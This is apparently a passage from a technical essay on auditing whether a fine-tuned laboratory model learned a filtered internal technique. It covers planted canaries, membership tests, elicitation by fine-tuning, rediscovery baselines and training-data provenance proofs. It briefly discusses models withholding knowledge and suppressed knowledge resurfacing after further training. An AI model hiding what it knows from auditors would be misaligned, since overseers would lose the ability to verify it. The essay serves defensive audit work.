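A hypothetical audit could combine a planted idea with a random draw, which has a known false positive rate. The laboratory invents a method for ordering training examples and calls it the Harrow schedule. The method involves ten choices, each between two options that work equally well. For instance, it can start with the shortest or longest examples, round group sizes up or down, and reset its counter before or after saving the model. The auditor tosses a coin for each choice. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible variants, so exposure can be at most 10 bits.

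Staff then describe the chosen variant in memos, meeting notes and code, wording each one differently. They add these documents to the fine-tuning data the same way the missed documents might have entered it.

To score the research model, the auditor writes 20 questions about each choice, none of which quotes the documents. Some of the questions reverse the order of the options, in case the model tends to pick the first. The auditor also puts the questions to the base model, meaning the pretrained model before any fine-tuning. The score of a variant v is

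score(v) = Σᵢ average over questions of [log₂ Pr(vᵢ | question, research model) − log₂ Pr(vᵢ | question, base model)]

where vᵢ is the option that the variant takes for choice i. Averaging over the questions makes this a measure of exposure over meaning, because no single wording determines the result.

The subtraction matters because the base model may already give one option a higher probability. Suppose the coin selected "shortest first", but the base model gives "longest first" a probability of 90%. After fine-tuning, the research model gives it 70%. The wrong option is still more likely, but the probability of the right one has tripled, from 10% to 30%. The right option therefore gains 1.58 bits and the wrong one loses 0.36.

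The auditor ranks the planted variant among all 1,024 by score. If fine-tuning moved the model towards the planted option on every choice, the variant ranks first and has an exposure of 10 bits. If the model moved the wrong way only on the choice where it moved least, the variant ranks second and has an exposure of 9 bits. A model independent of the draw ranks the planted variant kth or better with a probability of at most k/1,024, as Zhang and colleagues proved for random identifiers. The base model doesn't affect this guarantee, because its training ended before the coin tosses.

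The auditor can also ask the research model to implement the Harrow schedule 100 times. Running each program on inputs for which a choice's two options give different outputs identifies which option the program uses, whatever its variables are called. Suppose most of the programs agree with the planted variant on eight of the ten choices. Of the 1,024 variants, 56 agree with the planted one on at least eight, so the p-value is 56/1,024, or 5.5%. With nine matches it would be 11/1,024, or 1.1%.

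Writing 1,000 programs instead of 100 would measure the model's preferences more precisely, but it could not reduce the p-value below 1/1,024, because the only random draw was the ten coin tosses. To get stronger evidence, the laboratory would have to give the method more choices or plant several methods, which might affect how well the model learns each one.

A harder version of the test asks the model for code to order training examples, without naming the Harrow schedule. If the programs still follow the planted variant, the model can apply the method unprompted. If they don't, the model may have learned the method but used another, since the Harrow schedule has no advantage over its alternatives.

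A practical drawback of this design is that the research model might recommend the invented method to someone who doesn't know it is fake. The laboratory can't dismiss this risk as Cui and colleagues could, because it would be training its own model on false facts, whereas theirs would end up only in the models of developers who took pages without permission.

The test also covers only arbitrary details. The model may learn the useful core of a real technique more easily, because that core explains many results and pieces of code. A low score for the Harrow schedule therefore wouldn't show that the model had failed to learn the real technique, though a high score would show that this training procedure can teach a method through meaning as well as wording.

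### Models trained with and without the documents

A test of the real technique has no random draw, so it needs another model for comparison. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give the most detailed example of a test for knowledge that should be absent. They wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, and used harmless biology questions as a proxy for that knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered.

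The filter searched for terms taken from 24,453 scientific documents. The strict version removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the main pretraining corpus. In the last stage of training, a milder version passed such documents to a classifier and kept those the classifier judged harmless. Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' abilities in other subjects.

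O'Brien and colleagues had to fix their test questions because always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46%, while guessing should score 25%. They removed the questions that three other language models could answer correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions that showed no options, and scored each possible answer separately by its log-perplexity, adjusted for length. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test.

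Even these tests could mislead. When O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false versions of the biology documents, filtered models' scores often rose. The false documents were unlikely to have taught the right answers, so the researchers suspect that the models learned the subject's vocabulary and used it to guess. An auditor at the laboratory could easily mistake such guessing for knowledge of the technique, because the research model has learned the laboratory's vocabulary from thousands of harmless notes.

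The laboratory could write questions about its technique, discard any that an outside model answers correctly, and put the rest to three models:

- the base model
- the research model
- a copy of the research model whose fine-tuning data also includes the 40 documents

The third model is the easiest for the laboratory to get right, because the laboratory only has to add known documents, not find unknown ones. It also shows whether the questions work. If the model trained on all 40 documents can't answer them, the research model's failure means very little. If it answers well and the research model does no better than the base model, the research model's result is informative.

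If the research model scores higher than the base model, the cause could be the missed documents or general familiarity with the laboratory's work. To separate the two, the laboratory needs a fine-tuned model that lacks the technique. It could try to make one by filtering too much, as O'Brien and colleagues did, for example by removing everything the relevant team wrote in the relevant months. That would probably remove the renamed copy and the meeting note, but it would also remove harmless knowledge, so it could exaggerate the difference.

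Even broad filters can miss fragments. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that early language models sometimes learned things that seemed absent from their training data, and that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents. The laboratory's technique might remain as one line in a bug report and another in a list of experiment settings.

### Elicitation by further training

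A model can fail a knowledge test because it lacks the knowledge, was trained not to show it, or is withholding it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reviews studies in which knowledge that developers had tried to erase came back after rephrased questions or fine-tuning, sometimes on unrelated tasks. Elicitation is an attempt to bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't show, and its most thorough form changes the model's parameters.

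O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed by the best available methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid the suppression but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Those articles can't teach the missing biology, so a recovery after such training suggests that the model already had the knowledge.

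The laboratory could use the same approach by fine-tuning a copy of its research model on ordinary public text and repeating the questions about the technique. Training the copy on documents about the technique would be a stronger test, but the laboratory would then have to separate what the model already knew from what it had just learned.

A separate coin toss settled each of the ten choices in the Harrow schedule, so any five provide no information about the other five. The auditor could therefore fine-tune a copy of the model on documents that give only five choices, then test it on the rest. A model that had never trained on the schedule would get all five tested choices right with a probability of 1 in 32. The steps of a real technique are rarely this independent, so someone who knows half of them can often work out the others.

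Another approach is to measure how much fine-tuning a model needs to reach a given level of knowledge, since a model that already has the knowledge should need less. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) shows that this measure can mislead. The paper compares models trained on data without medical text to models trained on the same data and also trained to have a higher loss on medical text. At one billion parameters, the second kind needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical research as the first to match an unfiltered model, even though only the second kind had encountered medical text during training. Slow relearning can therefore come from resistance to learning as well as from ignorance, so an auditor should compare only models trained by similar methods.

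O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks give only a lower bound on what someone could elicit from the model, and that other attacks would probably elicit more. Their task was also easier than the laboratory's in some ways, because they removed a broad subject that already had a large set of test questions. The laboratory is testing for a single technique and may be able to write only a few dozen good questions about it.

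O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models, like unfiltered ones, could answer biology questions well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. If the laboratory's research model can search internal files, it might find a missed memo and use the technique without having learned it in training. The auditor should disable the search tool during the test and check separately what the tool can reach.

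### Rediscovery

Even if the research model passes the most convincing test by using the technique to solve a new problem, it might have worked out the technique from public knowledge. Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Reconstruction* how often models can do something similar. They gave seven leading models the titles and abstracts of a paper's earlier references and asked for five guesses at the paper's main idea. Other language models judged whether each guess matched. The study covered 643 papers in machine learning and five natural sciences.

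A single model's guesses matched 3.4% to 15.0% of the time, depending on the model and the field. When the four best models reviewed one another's proposals and chose the strongest, the match rate averaged 36.0%. It averaged 31.1% on 236 papers that appeared after the models' training data ended, so memory of the papers can't explain most of the system's success.

These figures count fairly general matches, because the judges saw only the paper's title and abstract, and some judges were much more lenient than others. A reference list is also a strong hint, since whoever chose the references already knew the paper's idea. But the laboratory's research model may have even better hints, because it has trained on thousands of notes about the problems the technique solves, including failed attempts. The models in the study also date from July 2026 or earlier, and later ones would probably do better.

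Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested whether models could rediscover algorithms by writing working code. They trained three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters not to reveal their knowledge of an algorithm, repeating this for 20 well-known algorithms. They then gave the models programming problems that required the algorithm, with a time limit that slower methods would exceed. The models could run their code and revise it after feedback. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help.

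Between them, the models recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms without hints. They recovered simple algorithms most often. Gemma 4 12B recovered Dijkstra's shortest-path method, which the canary search is based on, in 88% of attempts. Without hints, it never recovered Strassen's method for multiplying matrices, but it succeeded in 88% of attempts when the prompt explained the steps.

Even the successes may not be real rediscoveries, because the training may have left traces of the algorithm in the model. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat their recovery rates as rough upper limits on what these models could invent. Those limits apply to small models, and the laboratory's research model may be much more capable.

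A problem statement in the laboratory's test can also give away part of the technique, even if it says only that a fast solution exists. The auditor should keep the problems as free of hints as possible and give the same problems to a model that was not trained on the technique.

That comparison model has to lack more than the documents that state the technique. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes but does not run a test of whether AI can make discoveries. The test removes a known result from a model, along with its paraphrases, supporting results and anything else from which it follows in a few steps. If the model then derives the result from what remains, it has done more than recall it. The same kind of removal would give the laboratory a base rate for rediscovery, but deciding which supporting results to remove would be difficult. Removing too many would make the technique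 harder for the comparison model to rediscover than it was for the research model.

Arbitrary details can help to show whether a model absorbed a technique or rediscovered it. A model that works out the technique will probably arrive at the useful core, but it would match the laboratory's order for two interchangeable steps, or the laboratory's odd default values, only by coincidence.

Suppose a model trained without the technique has a 30% chance of finding it, and a model trained on it has a 90% chance of using it. Success is then three times as likely if the model absorbed the technique. If the odds of absorption were 1 to 9 before the test, a success raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of only 25%.

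Suppose the model's solution also matches the laboratory's version on three arbitrary details, each with two equally likely options. A model that rediscovers the technique would match all three one time in eight, so its probability of both finding the technique and matching the details falls from 30% to 3.75%. If a model that absorbed the technique would do both 60% of the time, the result is 16 times as likely under absorption. The odds of absorption become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%.

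The laboratory didn't choose its version of these details at random, so the one-in-eight chance of matching all three is only an assumption. Its programmers may always order such steps in the same way, and the research model could have learned that habit from their harmless code. The laboratory could get a better estimate by giving the core idea to a model trained on the harmless code but not on the technique, and counting how often its programs match all three details.

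## What a clean audit can certify: a worked example

Suppose every test of the research model comes back clean. The laboratory has observed only that these particular tests did not find the technique. How strongly each clean result suggests that the model did not absorb the technique depends on how often that test would have found it if it had been there.

Suppose also that the laboratory kept a record of every file it trained on and planted 300 canaries in the run that produced the research model. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting canaries in that run over auditing a separate copy, because the audit then measures the model that people will use.

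### No canary recovered

Each canary is a realistic memo with a randomly drawn setting. The auditor gives the model the text that comes before the setting, collects 20 completions, and never gets the right value. If this method recovers such settings at a rate p, and the 300 results are independent, the chance of recovering none is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the auditor has probability p of recovering each canary, the chance of recovering none of 300 is (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. At any higher rate, the auditor would have recovered at least one canary more than 95% of the time, so 1% is the 95% upper limit. When the auditor recovers none of n canaries, the limit is roughly 3/n.

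A limit of 1% per record is less reassuring for a group. If 40 records each had a 1% chance of recovery, the chance of recovering at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. To lower the group's limit to 5%, the laboratory would need about 2,300 canaries with no recoveries. Planting that many could itself raise their exposure, as experiments by Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest.

Such interactions also make it doubtful that 300 results from one run are independent. If the model retained or forgot the canaries in whole groups of ten, the auditor would have only 30 independent results, and the upper limit would be 9.5%.

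The limit applies only to records that are exchangeable with the canaries, meaning that nothing known beforehand makes their recovery more or less likely than a canary's. Another memo with a random setting might qualify, if the model trained on it equally often and at a similar point in the run. The 40 documents don't qualify, because nobody drew their contents at random and many related notes surround them. The limit also applies only to this way of prompting. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that other queries, especially adversarial prompts, might extract more than their tests did.

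The canary test therefore supports a statement like this:

> We planted 300 memos containing random settings, tried to recover each setting with 20 completions, and recovered none. If the results are independent, this method would recover at most about 1% of comparable settings (95% confidence).

### No document flagged

The auditor next runs a membership test with a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. A negative result has a probability of 90% if the document was in the training data and 99% if it wasn't, so it multiplies the odds of membership by 0.90/0.99, or 0.909. If the odds were even before the test, a negative result lowers the probability of membership only from 50% to 47.6%.

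Forty negative results look much stronger. If they are independent, the odds that all 40 documents were in the data, as opposed to none, change by a factor of

(0.90 / 0.99)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.022

Starting from even odds, the probability then falls to about 2%. But a filter that catches most of what it should would miss only a few documents, and negative results for the documents it removed are no evidence about the ones it missed. Each calculation in the table starts from even odds that the filter missed the given number of documents rather than none.

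| Documents missed | Probability after 40 negative results |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 10 | 28% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 1 | 48% |

Pooling the scores, as in dataset inference, would not help much either if the filter missed only a few.

Even the figure of 2% depends on independence. The 40 documents share much of their vocabulary, so a model may retain or forget them together. Suppose that one training run in five leaves a strong trace of them, and the test then finds 46%. The other runs leave no trace, so the test flags 1%, the same as for non-members. The true positive rate still averages 10%. But if all 40 documents were in the data, the chance of 40 negative results is now

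0.2 × 0.54⁴⁰ + 0.8 × 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.535

If none was, the chance is 0.99⁴⁰, or 0.669. The ratio is 0.8, so even odds fall only to 44%.

A badly set threshold can do similar damage. Jebreel and colleagues used reference models to set thresholds for a false positive rate of 0.001% on an image classifier. The actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely from model to model. A threshold that is too lenient mainly causes false alarms, but one that is too strict weakens every negative result. If the scores follow normal curves and the real false positive rate is 0.1% instead of 1%, the true positive rate drops from 10% to about 2%. After 40 negative results, the probability that all 40 documents were in the training data would then be nearly one third, but the auditor would still report 2%. To catch this error, the auditor can run the test on 1,000 similar documents that the model never trained on.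 The test should flag about ten of them.

The test also has to work on a case where the answer is known. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026), which examines audits of models that are supposed to have forgotten some data, requires this before any verdict. The laboratory can meet the requirement by fine-tuning a copy of the research model on the 40 documents. If the test flags nothing in that copy, then flagging nothing in the research model is not evidence that the research model is clean.

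*Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) compared models trained with and without a given year of market data, in 100 combinations of architecture, year and data split. The separation between the two groups' losses, in standardized units, ranged from −0.4 to 14.0. Where the separation was near zero, a loss test could not distinguish a successful deletion from a failed one.

Finally, the filter might have removed all 40 documents but missed a colleague's paraphrase. All 40 negative results would then be correct, yet the model would still have trained on the technique. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a membership test flags a text when the model trained only on a similar one. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on news articles and tested other articles that were not in the data. A loss test meant to flag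 5% of non-members flagged 88% of these articles when the model had trained on near-copies of them, but only 10% when it had trained on paraphrases with different wording. At those rates, if there was a 50% chance that a near-copy survived the filter, a negative result lowers it to about 11%. The same result lowers a 50% chance of a surviving paraphrase only to 49%.

What the laboratory can state is therefore mostly about a large failure of the filter:

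> Our membership test flagged none of the 40 documents. Assuming its results are independent, it had a 98.5% chance of flagging at least one if all 40 were in the training data, and a 34% chance of flagging at least one of those four if only four were.

### Knowledge of the technique

Neither calculation tests whether the model has learned the technique. The canary test measures recall of random settings, and the membership test checks whether particular documents were in the training data. A model can also learn what a document contains without training on it, as in the Harry Potter example from Zhang and colleagues.

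To answer this question, the laboratory needs to test for the technique itself, make some effort to elicit it, and compare the results with those of other models. Suppose it writes 30 questions. The base model answers 6 correctly, the research model 7, and the copy trained on the 40 documents 24. The copy's high score shows that the questions can detect knowledge gained from the documents. The research model's 7 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true success rate between about 10% and 42%, so it could still have noticeably more knowledge of the technique than the base model. A model could also have learned the one step that matters and fail most of the other questions.

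The research model correctly answered 7 of 30 questions about the technique, compared with 6 for the base model and 24 for a copy trained on the 40 documents. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not raise the research model's score. We cannot rule out a moderate difference between it and the base model.

### Records of the training data

With a complete training record, the laboratory can look up what it trained on instead of inferring it from the model's behaviour. The simplest record is a manifest, a list of every file. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes data provenance as a detailed record of where data came from and how it was changed before training. A manifest can hold this information along with a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing a single character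 gives a completely different one. If the manifest is complete and contains none of the 40 hashes, the laboratory did not train on those exact files, though it may have trained on a copy with one corrected typo.

An outsider, such as a customer or regulator, also needs evidence that the manifest is true. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a procedure for this, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data:

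1. The developer computes a random seed from the hashes of all the training data. The seed fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the data.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters, and later gives them to a verifier with the data and code.
3. The verifier checks that each checkpoint fits the data just before it unusually well, because models briefly memorize what they have most recently trained on.
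4. The verifier retrains a few segments, especially suspicious ones, and checks that the resulting parameters are close to those in the next checkpoint.

Changing one bit of the data would change the entire order, so a dishonest developer can't easily find a different dataset that fits the same checkpoints. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, the tests in the third step used 1% of the data. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new checks take 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any retraining.

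The memorization check cannot detect undeclared text, because the verifier doesn't have that text to test. Retraining a segment can detect it, and did when the added text came from a different source and equaled 5% of the segment's data. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient procedure of this kind is nearly certain to miss a change of only a few data points, the case that worries the laboratory. Their procedure also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the data is not known in advance.

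*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that signs a fingerprint of the data and the parameters at each training step, then replays a random 1% of steps to confirm that the declared data produced the recorded change. This made training at most 19% slower for a model with 2 billion parameters. If undeclared data affected 300 steps, the software would have about a 95% chance of replaying at least one of them, but only a 1% chance if the data affected a single step. The practical version assumes that the developer cannot tamper with the program that makes the record.

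The software also hashes every run of a fixed number of consecutive tokens. With runs of 32 tokens, a search for the 40 documents would find any quotation of at least that length, even in a renamed file or in the middle of a bug report. It would miss a copy with one word changed in every 30 tokens and nearly any paraphrase.

The laboratory would rather not show outsiders its notes. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit in which the developer first commits to a dataset and a model, then proves that training on that dataset produced that model. Auditors can later ask for the result of a computation on the committed material, which in principle could be whether a search for the 40 documents found anything. The survey notes that proving training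 is much harder than proving that a finished model produced an output, and Liu and Sharma consider proofs of training usually too slow to be practical.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to tie a fine-tuning run to the origin of its data and to a policy on how that data may be used. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves that an answer came from a model tied to approved datasets, but does not check how the model was trained. That proof would succeed if the dataset containing the missed meeting note had been approved.

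The same weakness affects every kind of record. A record can show which files the laboratory used, but somebody still has to recognize what they contain. The meeting note would appear in the manifest with a correct hash and a valid proof, and nobody would know that it described the technique.

The technique could also arrive in text written by another model. Suppose the laboratory summarized project notes with an assistant model that had been trained on the unfiltered documents. The summaries could carry the technique into the fine-tuning data in new words. Canaries similarly passed between models through generated emails in Mitchell and colleagues' experiment. The manifest would have to name the model that wrote each generated file. The laboratory would then need that model's training record, and so on back to a base model whose pretraining data the laboratory may never have seen.

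> The fine-tuning data contains no passage of 32 or more consecutive tokens from any of the 40 documents. We did not search for paraphrases, and we have no record of the base model's pretraining data.

A complete record may eventually help establish cause as well. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) describes a way to predict, without retraining, how a model would have behaved if its developer had left out a chosen part of the data. The proof depends on an assumption about how stable the training is, which Gunn has checked only in minimal experiments with a very small model. The laboratory would also have to know which files to leave out.

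### Matching the tests to the questions

The auditor's four questions call for different tests, and a clean result on one of them cannot stand in for the others.

| Question | Best available test | What a positive result shows | What a negative result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a given document in the training data? | Search of a complete training record. Without one, a rank test on a random identifier, or a membership test with reference models | Record: the laboratory used this text. Identifier: text from the document probably reached training. Membership test: the document or a near-copy probably did | Record: no exact copy in the recorded data. Model tests: weak evidence against membership |
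| Can someone recover its text? | Prompting and search, compared with passages the model never saw | The text is recoverable, and the document or a copy was probably in the data | These methods failed, though others might succeed |
| Does the model know the technique? | Questions and practical tasks, with elicitation and a copy trained on the documents | The model can state or use the technique, whatever the source | This effort brought out no such knowledge |
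| Did it learn the technique from this data? | Comparison with a similar model fine-tuned without the technique, plus a check of arbitrary details | The data probably supplied the technique | The data made no measurable difference, though the model may know the technique from elsewhere |

The laboratory can run a good test for every row except the last, because it has no fine-tuning data known to be free of the technique.

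### What auditors say about clean results

People who develop these tests are cautious about clean results. Mitchell and colleagues at Google call a low reading "a necessary but often insufficient condition for a model to be considered private". They recommend formal methods such as differential privacy in addition to audits. This advice is sound for personal records, but a differential privacy guarantee for single documents weakens quickly when dozens of documents contain the same secret.

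Schwarzschild and colleagues at OpenAI state that low extraction risk under one protocol is not enough evidence of low risk under another. They advise auditors to test whether a conclusion holds under plausible changes in the timing of the canaries, the other canaries in the data, and the information in the prompt. In their experiments, an auditor who tried only one design could have reached the opposite conclusion about the same dose.

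Following this advice weakens each claim. If the laboratory divides its 300 canaries among six designs, it has 50 of each, and no recoveries among 50 gives an upper limit of 5.8%. The pooled limit of 1% applies only to a population with the same mixture of designs, and nobody knows whether the missed documents would resemble that mixture or just one part of it. The laboratory should therefore report the six limits separately. If one design leads to recoveries, the certificate should include that result even if the other five are clean.

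### Why audit anyway

An audit that cannot rule out a small leak can still detect a large one. Suppose the laboratory decides in advance to investigate if the membership test above flags at least three of the 40 documents. This would happen 78% of the time if the filter never ran and all 40 were in the data, and 0.7% of the time if none were. Both figures assume independent results, but running the test takes little effort compared with the harm of not noticing that the filter never ran.

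Audits are also useful for comparing training methods. In Jebreel and colleagues' experiments on a standard image dataset, the likelihood ratio attack found 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Stronger measures against overfitting reduced this to 2.7%, and combining them with a pretrained starting model reduced it to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 97.0%. Such a comparison can be informative even if none of the rates would hold for a laboratory's memos. Schwarzschild and colleagues likewise make claims only about trends and comparisons, not absolute risk.

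The laboratory can test its filter without a model. It writes 100 documents about an invented technique, in the form of memos, meeting notes and code, and scatters them among its files before the filter runs. Staff then set the filter to remove documents about that technique and count how many remain. If none remain, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate for similar documents is about 3%. If eight remain and all are meeting notes, the laboratory knows it needs to fix how the filter handles meeting notes. Putting a random identifier in each document also lets the laboratory check the rest of the process. If identifiers that the filter removed have high exposure in the finished model, the text must have reached training some other way, perhaps through a cached copy.

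A membership test can also detect similar text that a filter leaves in the training data. Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from their news data with a standard tool set to 80% similarity, then trained again. The test, meant to flag 5% of non-members, still flagged about 92% of absent articles when the similar articles left in the data were only a 50% to 70% match. A laboratory that relied on such a tool to remove copies of its memos could learn from this test that many remained.

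### Wording the certificate

The statements above can all appear in a certificate, but readers will mostly remember its summary. A defensible one would be:

> We found no evidence that version 3 of the research model learned the technique. Our tests would probably have detected a complete failure of the filter, but they could have missed a few documents, a paraphrase, or text written by another model that knew the technique.

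The evidence does not support the claim "the model does not contain the technique". It also does not support "the model was not trained on the technique", because the record search covers only exact wording. "No sensitive documents were found in the training data" is true but misleading, because many readers would think it covers paraphrases too.

The certificate should list every test the laboratory ran, including any it abandoned, and state which thresholds it fixed in advance. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the laboratory ran ten tests and reported only the four with clean results. The certificate should also name the exact model version and say whether the model had access to internal files during the tests. If the laboratory fine-tunes the model again, even on a small set of new notes, it has to repeat the audit, because those notes could contain the paraphrase that the first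 filter happened to catch.
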